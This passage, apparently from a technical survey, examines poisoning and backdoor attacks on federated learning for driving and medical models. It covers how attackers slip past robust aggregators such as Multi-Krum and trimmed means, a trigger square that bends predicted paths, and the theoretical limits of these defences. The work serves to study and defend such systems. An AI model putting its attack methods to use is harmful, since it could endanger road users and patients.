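The predictions are better evidence than the error of whether the attack succeeded. With Multi-Krum and RoFL, the models predicted an angle of exactly zero for every image, as the attacker's chosen model does. A network that had merely trained too briefly would normally still predict slightly different angles for different images, so the attack very likely succeeded against these two rules. With self-centered clipping, the honest cars' models predicted angles that were always positive and much too small. A partly successful attack, short training, or both could explain this. A run without an attacker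 and a log of the updates that each rule accepted would settle the question. The log would be particularly interesting for Multi-Krum, because its score measures how far an update lies from others, and an update that cancels ten others should lie far from all of them.

No car drove anywhere in this test, not even in simulation. The models only predicted angles for recorded images. Loquercio and colleagues give some idea of what steering straight ahead means in motion, because they flew a drone with their own network, which had a steering error of 0.109 on the Udacity images. On a route with two curves of about 60 degrees, it covered 245 metres on average before stopping or colliding. Flying straight ahead, it covered 28. (The network also slowed the drone down for obstacles, so steering accounts for only part of the difference.)

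Ordinary testing would catch a car that never turns, and no manufacturer would release it. The experiment matters for safety because it shows that one participant in eleven could probably overwrite a model despite the aggregator. An attacker with that much control could presumably choose a model that passes the usual tests. Raynal and Troncoso mention backdoors as a possible target but did not try one.

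### A diabetes model that never found diabetes

The medical test shows how a careless evaluation could miss a failure of this kind. In *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Grama, Musat and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict diabetes from measurements such as blood pressure, body mass index and glucose. Of the 768 women's records they had, they divided 614 among ten simulated hospitals for training and used 154 for testing. The bad participants either swapped the labels in their data before training or sent noisy weights. Multi-Krum did best against them in one of the tests.

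Raynal and Troncoso used the same data with two malicious participants out of ten and the more capable attacker. With all three aggregators, every model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, so the error rate settled at 32%, the share of patients who had the disease. On a test set of 154, that would be about 49 people, all of whom the model missed. Because 32% was also the best error rate in the original work, someone looking only at the error rate could conclude that the attack had failed.

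The coincidence should also raise doubts about the original study. If a model can reach a 32% error rate by never diagnosing anyone, the same rate does not show that the honest hospitals had learned anything useful either.

Steering has the same problem, because most driving is nearly straight, so a model that never turns is nearly right most of the time. A carmaker would therefore need separate error figures for bends and junctions, just as a hospital needs to know the share of diabetics that a model misses.

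### Stricter and looser thresholds

Raynal and Troncoso argue that a stricter threshold only slows an attacker down, because the attacker can stay below it in every round and let the small changes add up. With a threshold of δ, reaching a target model at distance D from the current one takes roughly D/δ rounds, so a distance of 50 and a threshold of 1 mean about 50 rounds. Halving the threshold doubles the time, but also halves the largest step that an honest participant can contribute.

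This estimate understates how many rounds the attacker needs. In an average over eleven cars, one update at distance 1 moves the result by only 1/11, so the attack would take 550 rounds instead of 50. The honest cars also train from the shifted model in the next round and should pull it back towards what their data support.

Their experiments with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, do show the dilemma, though. There were twenty participants, two of them malicious, and training lasted 50 rounds. They varied the threshold of self-centered clipping:

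- At δ = 0.5 the attacker made slow progress, but the participants learned nothing, even in a run without any attacker.
- At δ = 1 they learned something. The attacker gained influence without taking over the model by the end.
- At δ = 5 they learned quickly, and the attacker soon had full control.

Letting each participant set its threshold automatically, based on how much its neighbours' updates differed from its own, weakened the defence. The attacker could deliberately increase these differences, which almost tripled the average threshold and so tripled the speed of the attack.

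The results also depended heavily on how similar the participants' data were. When the honest participants held similar digits, they learned under all three aggregators and the attack advanced slowly. Raynal and Troncoso expect that the attack would have succeeded eventually, but they are extrapolating from a falling curve that might level off. When the participants held different digits, none of them learned, and with Multi-Krum the model ended up almost exactly at the attacker's target. A real fleet resembles this second case more than the driving test did, since cars in Norway and Spain record different roads.

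Strict rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Grama and colleagues ran a second test with data from 297 heart patients and five hospitals, adding random noise to the weights for privacy. Multi-Krum failed to produce an accurate model even though all the hospitals were honest. Another rule, which blocks participants whose updates repeatedly look bad, blocked three hospitals when only two were bad, including an honest one. Five hospitals are too few to reliably estimate how often such mistakes happen. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) study the loss of accuracy without an attack and found almost no earlier theoretical work on it. Their paper is related to Raynal and Troncoso's work but is not a reply to it.

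### Judging an update by its effect

The other family of aggregators tries an update out. The server or the receiving car runs the model on some test examples and compares its behaviour π, usually an error measure, with that of a reference model:

R = π(θ) − π(θ*)

With error-rate-based rejection (ERR), a participant evaluates each update by combining all the updates it has received, once with that update and once without it. R is the error rate with the update minus the error rate without it, so a large positive R means that the update increases the error rate. For example, if the error rate is 8.3% with a certain car's update and 8.0% without it, R is 0.3 percentage points. ERR always rejects the f updates with the largest R, even when every participant is honest.

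In RD-SVM, a rule for decentralized learning, each participant compares a neighbour's model with its own current model using the hinge loss, which penalises wrong answers and barely correct ones. The participant rejects the neighbour's model if that model has the higher loss. A car that has only driven on dry roads would test an ice-trained model on dry roads, find it slightly worse, and reject it.

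Raynal and Troncoso tested these two rules only on MNIST, so there are no driving results for this family. They set up ten honest participants and varied how much data one of them had. Honest updates can still make a model worse, and this participant had to identify the ones that did. The experimenters determined the correct answers by evaluating every update on the whole of MNIST.

When the participant held a tenth of the training data, roughly an equal share, it accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates with RD-SVM and 36.9% with ERR. When it had examples of only two of the ten digits, half the updates it accepted were harmful. It judged updates much better once it had examples of eight digits. A server that judged updates with its own test set had much the same problems.

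These rates are high for a setting without an attacker, and a skilled attacker could raise them. But the figures count every harmful update equally, whether it ruins the model or makes it slightly worse. An update with almost no effect is hard to classify and does little damage if it is accepted. A tenth of MNIST's training set, about 6,000 images, is enough to detect a model that has stopped working, so most of the mistakes probably involved updates with small effects, though these can add up over many rounds.

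### Why a good judge has little to learn

Raynal and Troncoso explain these results with two games, of the kind that cryptographers use to define security.

In the judging game, a referee prepares one benign and one harmful update, tosses a coin, and shows the player one of the two. The player has its own data and sometimes extra information, such as the other participants' updates. It wins if it can tell which kind it was shown. A player who relies on distance can do no better than guess if even one harmful update exists within the threshold, because the attacker will send that one.

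In the learning game, the player trains a model using only its own data and wins if the model's expected error is within a margin ε of the best achievable. Raynal and Troncoso define a participant's learning potential as the gap between how well it does in this game with everybody's data and how well it does with its own. A participant with high learning potential has a lot to gain from collaborating.

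Their theorem states that, for aggregators that judge updates by their effect, a participant's advantage in the judging game is proportional to its advantage in the learning game. A participant that can judge updates accurately could therefore have trained a good model alone, and has little to learn from the others.

One half of the proof uses a textbook result. Write L(m) for a model's true average error over all conditions, and L_S(m) for its error on a participant's own data S. Suppose that the data are so representative that the two differ by at most ε/2 for every model. Let m_S be the model with the lowest error on S, which is what training looks for, and m* the best model there is. Then

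L(m_S) ≤ L_S(m_S) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(m*) + ε/2 ≤ L(m*) + ε

The first and last steps hold because the data are representative, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower error on S than m_S. So if a car can use its images to estimate every model's error to within one percentage point, it can train a model on its own whose error is within two points of the best model's.

If a participant could learn a lot from somebody else's data, those data must cover situations that its own do not, and in those situations it cannot tell a good update from a bad one. For example, a car that has never driven on ice has the most to learn from an update about ice but is the least able to check it.

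### How far the argument reaches

Raynal and Troncoso's proof sketches make it plausible that judging and learning improve together, but they do not derive a fixed ratio between the two, so the word "proportional" is too strong.

A more important gap is in the words "every model". Training searches through an enormous number of possible networks, so the data must measure all of them well. A judge only has to measure the models that actually arrive. For that, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives the number of test images that suffices:

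n = ln(2k/α) / (2t²)

Here k is the number of models to judge, t the tolerated error in each measurement, and α the probability that any measurement is off by more than t. 738 images are enough to measure one model's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Judging 100 cars in each of 1,000 rounds means judging 100,000 models, but this raises the number only to about 3,040. The number does not depend on the size of the network. Nguyen and colleagues' simulated cars had 3,553 images each, so in theory a single car has enough images to judge a whole fleet's updates, although thirteen times as many would still be a small training set for a road vehicle.

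The test set would have to be larger in practice, because the formula assumes independent images and consecutive video frames are almost identical. The formula also assumes that the updates do not depend on the test images. An attacker can learn something about those images from which of its updates were accepted, so the server would have to keep the images secret and replace them from time to time. Still, a trusted test set can be good enough for judging updates even if it is much too small for training. To that extent, the conflict between robustness and learning is less general than the theorem suggests.

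It comes back for rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of the test images show ice, and that an update raises the error rate on ice from 10% to 100%. The overall error rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, which is within the five-point tolerance, so the update passes. A carmaker should collect a few thousand images of icy roads to close this gap. But the more such images it has, the less it needs the fleet to train its model for ice. Nobody can build a test set for conditions that nobody has thought of, and a large fleet is most useful for those conditions.

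Raynal and Troncoso did not test hybrids that combine both kinds of rule. They don't expect hybrids to escape the conflict, since measuring distance does not correct a poor judgement of behaviour. That seems right in the case of ice. A hybrid might still do better against crude attacks, because an attacker would have to stay close to the reference and also do well on images it cannot see.

The attacker in the experiments had several advantages that a car's owner might not have. It saw all the other updates before sending its own, it knew which aggregation rule the server used, and it was one of only eleven participants. The server could remove the first advantage by collecting all the updates before showing any of them to anyone. Raynal and Troncoso reply that the attacker can estimate the current updates from earlier rounds with little loss. That works best when the attacker takes part in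 most rounds, as a partner company would. It would be much harder for a private car that the server selects only occasionally, along with a hundred others. The experiment is therefore a better model of eleven companies training together than of a fleet of thousands of cars.

The argument rules out only a perfect filter. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that participants who want to learn from others must always accept some risk of manipulation. They infer that the aggregators are unsuitable wherever errors can cause physical harm, but this does not follow without a figure for the size of the risk. The UN's new rules for automated driving require freedom from unreasonable risk, not from all risk. A developer could concede that a few harmful updates will get in but argue that they cannot change the model much. Theorems on Byzantine participants provide this kind of bound. The judging game cannot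 test such a claim because it records only whether a harmful update gets past the judge, not how much harm it then does.

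## What the theorems on Byzantine participants guarantee

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) determined how far any method can limit the damage when f of the n participants are Byzantine and the honest ones have different data. They also found that the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine participants at which every method fails, can be well below one half, the value given in earlier theory.

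These theorems concern a model that is good for the honest participants on average. For each honest participant i, the loss L_i(θ) is the error of a model with weights θ on that participant's own data, and L_H(θ) is the average of these losses over the set H of honest participants. A method succeeds if the L_H of its final model is within a stated margin ε of the lowest possible value, whatever the Byzantine participants send and without the method knowing who they are.

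### How far honest participants disagree

A participant's gradient, written ∇L_i, lists how steeply its loss rises with each weight, and is zero at a minimum. Allouah and colleagues describe heterogeneity by how much the honest gradients differ from their average. The honest participants satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible θ,

(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

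where the sum runs over the honest participants and |H| is their number. The left side is the variance of their gradients. G² limits the disagreement that remains at the best common model, where the average gradient is zero but data from Norway may still pull the weights one way and data from Spain the other. B limits how fast the disagreement may grow as the model gets worse.

Most earlier theorems used G alone, which excludes even very simple problems. For example, if two honest participants train a single weight θ and their gradients are θ and 0, the average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4. The variance is 25 at θ = 10 and 2,500 at θ = 100, so no fixed G² can bound it for every θ. With B = 1, the condition holds for every θ even if G = 0, because the square of the average gradient is also θ²/4.

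### Robust averaging

The second definition describes the aggregator. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x_1, …, x_n and any group S of n − f participants,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the group's updates and the sum runs over the group. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − f because any of them might be the honest one. A small κ is good, and a plain average has no finite κ at all.

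No rule can make κ as small as it likes. Suppose that 20 cars send a value for one weight, that fifteen send 0 and five send 1, and that the server allows for five Byzantine cars. The fifteen zeros might be the honest group. They have no variance, so the right side of the inequality is zero and the rule has to output exactly 0. But the five cars that sent 1 might be honest cars that drove on ice, with five attackers hiding among the zeros. The honest average is then 5/15, or 0.33. The squared error is 0.11 and the variance 0.22, so κ is at least 0.5. The same argument for any n and f gives

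κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

An honest minority with unusual data can look exactly like a group of attackers, so even the best-designed robust aggregator has to ignore the five ice cars in this example.

### The breakdown point and the unavoidable error

Allouah and colleagues proved that a method can guarantee a finite error only if

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and that, below this point, the margin ε cannot be smaller than

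(1/(8μ)) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

Here μ is the minimum curvature of the average loss. This version applies to bowl-shaped losses with a single minimum. Neural networks have more complicated losses, so for them the goal in the theorems is only to find a point where the average gradient is small. The lower bound on that gradient's squared size is the same expression with 1/4 in place of 1/(8μ).

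They also proved an upper bound for gradient descent with a robust aggregator. Averaged over many steps, the squared gradient is at most κG²/(1 − κB²) if κB² is below 1. With the smallest conceivable κ, this bound equals f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G², four times the lower bound, but they knew of no rule that reaches that κ. The table gives the bounds for 20 participants with B = 1 and G² = 1. The last column is for the trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. It uses the κ that Allouah's group had proved for this rule.

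| Byzantine participants out of 20 | No method can guarantee less than | An ideal rule would guarantee | Trimmed mean guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.27 | nothing |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | nothing |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3 | nothing |
| 7 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A value of 1 means that the remaining squared gradient is as large as the limit on the honest participants' disagreement at their best common model. An ideal rule reaches this value with five Byzantine participants. With seven, f/n is 0.35, past the breakdown point of one third. The trimmed mean's guarantee ends much earlier, at three. Some of that gap may come from loose proofs rather than the rule itself.

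Seven attackers among 20 cars can defeat every method, even though the other thirteen are honest. Consider a single weight again. Seven cars have data that strongly favour a distant value z, seven have data that strongly favour 0, and for the other six the weight hardly matters. The right answer is 0 if the first seven are the attackers, but close to z if the second seven are, because the other six have little effect on it. The server receives the same 20 gradients in both cases, so no method can distinguish them. The proof lets z move further away as the weight matters less to the six, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

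Whether such a fleet is possible depends on B. Suppose seven honest gradients equal a and six are near zero. Their average is 7a/13, and their variance is 6/7 of the squared average, which B = 1 allows. If six equal a and eight are near zero, the ratio is 8/6, which B = 1 rules out. In general, f honest gradients equal a and n − 2f are near zero, so the ratio is (n − 2f)/f. Setting this equal to B² gives the breakdown point. If B is zero, no honest gradients can be near zero while the others equal a, and the breakdown point returns to one half.

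Better training algorithms do not remove the error floor caused by heterogeneity. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound from heterogeneity for robust gradient descent with and without momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyzes a newer training method, and its upper bound also contains a heterogeneity term that no choice of step size or momentum removes.

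### Tests of the theory, and the trouble with measuring G and B

Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding a different digit, and between one and nine Byzantine participants, which sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The four robust aggregators tested failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. The older theory, which put the limit at one half, could not explain this, but the new theory can if B² is about 2 in this problem. The failure of four aggregators against one attack doesn't prove that every aggregator would fail beyond a quarter.

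To compare the old and new bounds on MNIST, they needed values for G and B, which they describe as difficult to compute because the condition covers every possible θ. They trained a model without attackers, then drew a straight line from it to a very distant point. They measured the honest participants' gradients at 101 places along the line and picked the G and B that gave the smallest bound.

This is reasonable for illustrating a theorem but would be weak evidence in a safety case. The disagreement may be larger away from the line. On a finite line, some finite G always fits, and the search covered only values of B below the breakdown limit, so the method could never have shown that a system was past its breakdown point. The method also requires a run in which every participant is known to be honest. A carmaker could do such a run with test cars it controls, but would then have to argue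 that these cars disagree as much as the customers' cars do.

### Rules in practical use

The gap in the table between the ideal rule and the trimmed mean explains much of the later work on aggregators. One remedy is nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it before aggregation. The four rules in the MNIST test used it. Mixing brings κ down to a fixed multiple of the theoretical minimum, but the multiple can be large. For Krum, which picks the single update with the lowest Multi-Krum score, the proven multiple is 56.

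Another method, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups and then applies a robust aggregator to the group averages. This reduces heterogeneity, but *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that groups of two can lower a breakdown point of one half to one quarter. With 20 cars in ten pairs, five attackers in separate pairs can corrupt half of the averages.

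Multi-Krum, one of the rules that failed in the steering experiment, had no proof of robustness until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. The paper shows that Multi-Krum's κ is finite, but at least four times the theoretical minimum when fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine. With B = 1, the condition κB² < 1 can therefore hold only if fewer than one participant in six is Byzantine, half the share that an ideal rule could tolerate. Even below that share, the condition has not been proven to hold, because the paper's upper bound on κ is always above 1. The published bounds therefore do not yet guarantee that Multi-Krum converges when B = 1, however few attackers there are.

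The steering result, in which one car probably overwrote the model, is compatible with a proof that the aggregator is robust. If the server allowed for one malicious car among eleven, the upper limit on κ is about 2.5. The combined update then lay no farther from the honest updates' average than about 1.6 times their typical distance from it. Honest updates can differ from one another by much more than their average moves the model, particularly late in training, so an attacker who can shift the result by 1.6 times that spread may be able to cancel the honest cars' progress in every round.

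Large models add a further difficulty. The definition of κ sums the variance over all the weights. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the variance in the single direction where the honest updates differ most. By this measure, the error of medians and trimmed means can grow with the square root of the number of weights, because an attacker can shift every weight by an amount too small to notice, and the shifts add up. In the steering network, which has 317,729 weights, shifting each weight by 0.01 moves the model a distance of 5.6.

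Lee and colleagues' aggregator, RandEigen, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, discards those that lie far out along it, and repeats until the variance stops falling much. Its error has a limit that does not grow with the number of weights in the model. Earlier rules with such a limit were too slow for large networks, but RandEigen's running time is nearly proportional to the amount of data it receives. In tests, it stopped ten attacks and stayed effective with 20% of the updates corrupted. The proof holds only if fewer than one in twelve updates are corrupted, which allows at most one corrupted car in a group of 20. Lee and colleagues also warn that limiting the error in each step is not a complete defence, because an attack might succeed by biasing every step slightly.

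Without a server, the guarantees are weaker still. A Byzantine car can prevent its peers from collecting the same set of updates, so the honest cars also need a procedure for reaching nearly the same result. In the standard procedure, each car repeatedly picks a point that is certain to lie among the honest updates. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, note that this procedure needs more participants than the model has weights, and call it only of theoretical interest. For the steering network, tolerating one Byzantine car would take more than 317,730 cars. Their own method works with far fewer, but its approximation guarantee again weakens with the square root of the number of weights.

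### The price when nobody attacks

Robustness can introduce error even when every participant is honest. Suppose that all 20 cars from the earlier example are honest, with fifteen sending 0 and the five ice cars sending 1. The correct average is now 0.25, but a rule built to withstand five Byzantine cars still has to output 0 because it receives the same 20 numbers as before.

Yang and colleagues proved the general result that the more Byzantine participants a rule is built to tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. For a rule that tolerates f̂ of them, κ is at least f̂/(n − f̂) even without an attack. In the example, this lower bound is 5/15, or 0.33.

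Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the result to cases where some attackers are present but the server has guessed their number wrongly. If f̂ is the guess and f the true number, there are problems for which the remaining squared gradient is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂) · G²

With 20 participants, two attackers and G² = 1, a correct guess gives 0.13. Guessing five triples it to 0.38.

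Underestimating the number of attackers is much worse than overestimating it. Suppose that a trimmed mean allows for five attackers but there are six, and that each sends 1,000. The rule drops five of these values and averages the sixth with nine others, which moves the result by about 100. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge at any constant step size. A cautious developer will therefore guess high, although the rule then discards more honest values in every round.

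These are worst cases, and the usual loss of accuracy may be small. Lee and colleagues lost at most 2% when they ran RandEigen without an attack. On a driving data set, though, it would matter a great deal which conditions the loss affected, and in the example of the 20 cars it affects only driving on ice.

### Attackers who can only falsify data

Most car owners could do much less than a Byzantine participant. An owner might show the camera false road signs, but the carmaker's software would still compute the update. One would naturally expect better guarantees against this weaker attacker.

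*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best guarantees on the training loss against Byzantine participants are also the best possible against participants who only poison their data. That result concerns worst cases, but according to *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), the plain average can beat robust aggregators when attackers only falsify labels and the honest participants' data differ strongly.

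Byzantine participants may harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data does. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the trained model can change if a single training example of one honest participant changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do well on its training data and badly on other data. For bowl-shaped losses and a near-optimal aggregator, the extra sensitivity is of order f/(n − f) with poisoned data. With Byzantine participants, it is of order √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up at least a third of the total. For f = 7 and n = 20, these expressions equal 0.54 and 1.08, and for f = 9 they equal 0.82 and 2.12. The size of the gap below one third is an open question, though Byzantine attacks also did more damage than poisoned data there in a simulation with 15 participants.

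The proof relies on Byzantine participants who watch the honest updates, notice when one example has changed, and switch to sending something completely different. A participant who has to fix its false data before training starts cannot do this, and its updates are still gradients of some loss. Protecting the training software in the cars is therefore worthwhile even though it leaves the cameras exposed. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that each update comes from the data its sender committed to, combined with a robust aggregator against the false data that remain.

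### From an average gradient to a car on the road

For a neural network, the theorems guarantee a small average gradient, which does not imply that the model is good. The attacker's model in the steering experiment is an example. In an ordinary layered network whose weights are all zero, a small change to any single connection leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero for every parameter except the constant that the last layer adds to its output. The gradient for that constant is also close to zero if the recorded left and right turns balance out. A model that always steers straight ahead can therefore satisfy the guarantee almost perfectly.

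The version for bowl-shaped losses does limit the loss itself, but only on average. Suppose a proof guarantees that the mean squared steering error, with angles in radians, is at most 0.0001 above the best possible. If that 0.0001 is spread evenly over all scenes, it amounts to an error of about half a degree in each. If it is concentrated in one scene out of 10,000, the error there is a full radian, or 57 degrees. At ten images a second, such a scene would come up about every 17 minutes. An attacker would choose the second distribution, which satisfies the guarantee just as well as the first.

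The average is also taken over the honest participants' data, so it covers black ice only to the extent that honest cars have recorded it. The theorem includes no operational design domain, so a developer would have to show separately that the fleet's data represent the domain defined in the safety case.

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that engineers rarely get a stronger guarantee than a bounded loss. A bridge designer, for example, works with a known limit on the size of flaws in steel and adds a margin. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), an early analysis of medians and trimmed means, makes a similar case for rules that reach the theoretical optimum: "we pay a price that is unavoidable" and otherwise get the best possible accuracy. Developers can also use a lower bound to decide when to stop looking for a better aggregator and instead reduce heterogeneity or exclude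 participants.

This is a good argument for including the theorems in a safety case, to support the claim that a given number of bad participants can shift training only by a limited amount. It would be stronger if the developer could check the theorems' inputs the way a bridge designer can test samples of steel. But f depends on what attackers decide to do, and G and B depend on data that the developer cannot see. Tests of the finished model would still have to cover individual scenes.

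Under the formula, a larger fleet lowers the bound if the number of faulty cars stays fixed, but not if their share of the fleet does. With B and G² still equal to 1 and two cars hacked, going from 20 participants to 100 cuts an ideal rule's bound from 0.14 to 0.02. If a software fault affects one car in ten, the bound is 0.14 whether the fleet has 20 cars or 10,000.

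## Targeted attacks on trajectory and road-condition models

A limit on average error still lets an attacker choose where the errors occur. A targeted attack changes what the model does in one kind of situation and leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. The situation may be an ordinary one, such as standing water on the road, or one the attacker creates by placing a trigger in front of the camera, in which case the fault is a backdoor. Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on driving models trained by simulated fleets.

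### A planted turn

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to predict a car's path from a single camera image. The images came from Zenseact's open data set, recorded in 14 European countries. They took the correct path from the recording car's own positions, as 17 points reaching about 150 metres ahead. They divided 72,000 images among 40 simulated cars over 30 rounds, giving each car 60 new images per round. Four of the 40 cars were malicious. The server drew ten cars at random each round, so about 70% of rounds included at least one malicious car, and about 4% included three or four.

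The FLStealth attack is designed to degrade the model as much as possible while sending updates that resemble honest ones. The Off-Track Attack leaves normal predictions unchanged but bends the predicted path to the right when a coloured square appears in the image.

The table gives the model's average error under several defences. Multi-Krum, FLTrust and PCA Defence compare updates with one another or with an update that the server computes itself. LFR and Loss Defence remove the updates that do worst on the server's own test images, and LossFusion runs both and keeps the better model.

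| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Off-Track, ordinary images | Off-Track, images with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.11 | 342 billion | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 2.2 billion | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 42.5 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.28 |

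FLStealth did enormous damage wherever it got past the defence, but nobody would release a model with an error in the billions. A manufacturer would also discover, in its first simulation, the failures caused by the attacks that Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) simulated in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*. Their cars learned to drive on a virtual highway by trial and error. Without an attack, they avoided collisions in every test under all four aggregation rules. Three attacks cut the share of collision-free tests to between 7 and 14%, except that the trimmed mean withstood one of them completely.

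The Off-Track Attack is more worrying. With four of the seven rules, the poisoned model scored slightly better on ordinary images than the model trained without an attack. These differences are probably due to chance, but they mean a test on such images would not have revealed the attack.

Garg and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any defence stopped this attack. They call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective because the square raised the error by only about 0.2, but they also conclude that no existing defence countered the attack. Their pictures support the second claim. With Multi-Krum, the square raised the error by only 0.06, but the predicted paths still turned when it appeared. They also photographed a person on a road in Singapore holding up a laptop that showed the pattern. The model trained with LossFusion predicted a path to the right, away from the car's intended direction.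 With the person edited out, it predicted a sensible path.

The error score is a poor measure of this attack. It averages over all 17 points of the path, but the attack moves only the five farthest, which begin about 95 metres ahead. Garg and colleagues also give no score for an unpoisoned model on images with the square, so some of the increase in error may come from the square hiding part of the road. A better measure would compare each predicted path with the same model's prediction for the same image without the square.

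A defence also has to work nearly every time. Garg and colleagues saw some defences cancel the attack in individual rounds, but once the attack got through, every car received the trigger and later rounds could reinforce it. Malicious cars took part in about 21 of the 30 rounds. If a defence had a 90% chance of stopping the attack in each of those rounds, independently, it would still have an 89% chance of failing at least once.

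### Water taken for dry road

An attacker who falsifies labels doesn't need a trigger. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, studied models that judge the road surface from camera images, so that a car can adjust its speed, braking and suspension. Liu and Papadimitratos work at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. One of their models sorted surfaces into six classes from dry to ice. They simulated 40 vehicles, of which 12 were malicious, and selected eight per round. The malicious vehicles labelled images of standing water as dry road. (The paper also mentions passing off ice as dry, but only as an example.)

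With plain averaging, the attack reduced overall accuracy from 87.1% to 83.4% on average across three types of network. The share of water images that the models recognised fell much further, from 80% to 56%. Similar attacks made the models mistake gravel for asphalt and severely uneven roads for smooth ones, and recognition of the targeted class again fell by about 23 percentage points. The paper also reports how often the models mistook the targeted class for the false one, but in several rows this share and the share recognised correctly add up to more than 100%, so the recognition figures are safer to use.

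Standard robust aggregators sometimes did worse than plain averaging. In the uneven-road test, one network still recognised 47% of severely uneven surfaces with averaging, but only 22% with the median. The test deliberately gave vehicles different mixtures of road types, so the median probably suppressed updates from honest vehicles that had seen many bad roads. With another network, on the friction task, the median did better than averaging.

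Liu and Papadimitratos's own defence, FLARE, examines only the weights that feed directly into the two classes in dispute, because honest and malicious vehicles change these weights in opposite directions. It also bars vehicles it repeatedly flags as suspicious. In its best friction result, it restored recognition of water to 74%, compared with 80% without an attack. With another network, it reached only 57%, compared with 77% without an attack.

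The follow-up, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), narrowed the gap further. It also considers the direction of the updates, rates each vehicle over time, and subtracts an excluded vehicle's past contributions from the model. Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each round. They report that FedTrident performed comparably to training without an attack and recognised the targeted class 9.49% better on average than the best earlier defence.

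This success depends on some settings that would be risky in a real fleet. A vehicle starts with a rating of 0.80 and gains 0.05 for each update that passes. It loses 0.15 for a suspicious update, 0.30 for a second in a row and 0.45 for a third. The server excludes it when the rating reaches zero, so three suspicious updates in a row are enough. Each vehicle takes part in about 12 of the 60 rounds. If an honest vehicle drove on such unusual roads that the detector flagged half its updates at random, it would have at least a 58% chance of being excluded. The server would then also remove what the model had learned from it about those roads.

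FedTrident's detector also divides the updates into two groups in every round and discards the denser one as poisoned. With 30 attackers among 100 vehicles, only about 3 in 10,000 rounds of 20 vehicles would have no attacker, so the assumption of two groups almost always holds. In a fleet with no attackers, the rule would discard honest vehicles' updates every round. The 2025 paper avoided methods that always form two groups for this reason.

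### Why average accuracy misses a planted fault

If the scene that triggers a fault makes up one frame in 100,000 and the model fails on it every time, average accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points. When a model is right on 95% of 10,000 independent test frames, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points from chance alone, which is 200 times larger.

The test may not contain the scene at all. If p is the scene's share of all frames and n is the number of test frames, the chance of including it at least once is

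1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/100,000 and n = 10,000, the chance that the scene appears at least once is about 10%. Raising that to 95% would take about 300,000 frames. Even then, the scene might appear only once, and someone would have to recognize that the error on it mattered among thousands of ordinary mistakes. Video makes detection harder still, because a car that passes the scene may record 30 nearly identical frames of it, so the same share of frames comes from a thirtieth as many encounters.

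A scene that appears in only one of every 100,000 test frames can still occur often across a fleet. If ten thousand cars each drive for an hour a day and process ten frames a second, the fleet processes 360 million frames daily. At the same rate, the scene would appear in 3,600 of those frames, or in about 120 separate encounters of 30 frames each.

The fault was easier to see in the tests with water than it would be on the road. If the six classes were equally common in the test images, a 23.6-point fall in accuracy on one class would reduce overall accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the 3.7 observed. If standing water made up one frame in 100, the same fault would reduce overall accuracy by only 0.24 points.

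Liu and Papadimitratos propose a score that penalises dangerous confusions more heavily. They put the classes in order of danger and weight each mistake by

(e/2)^k

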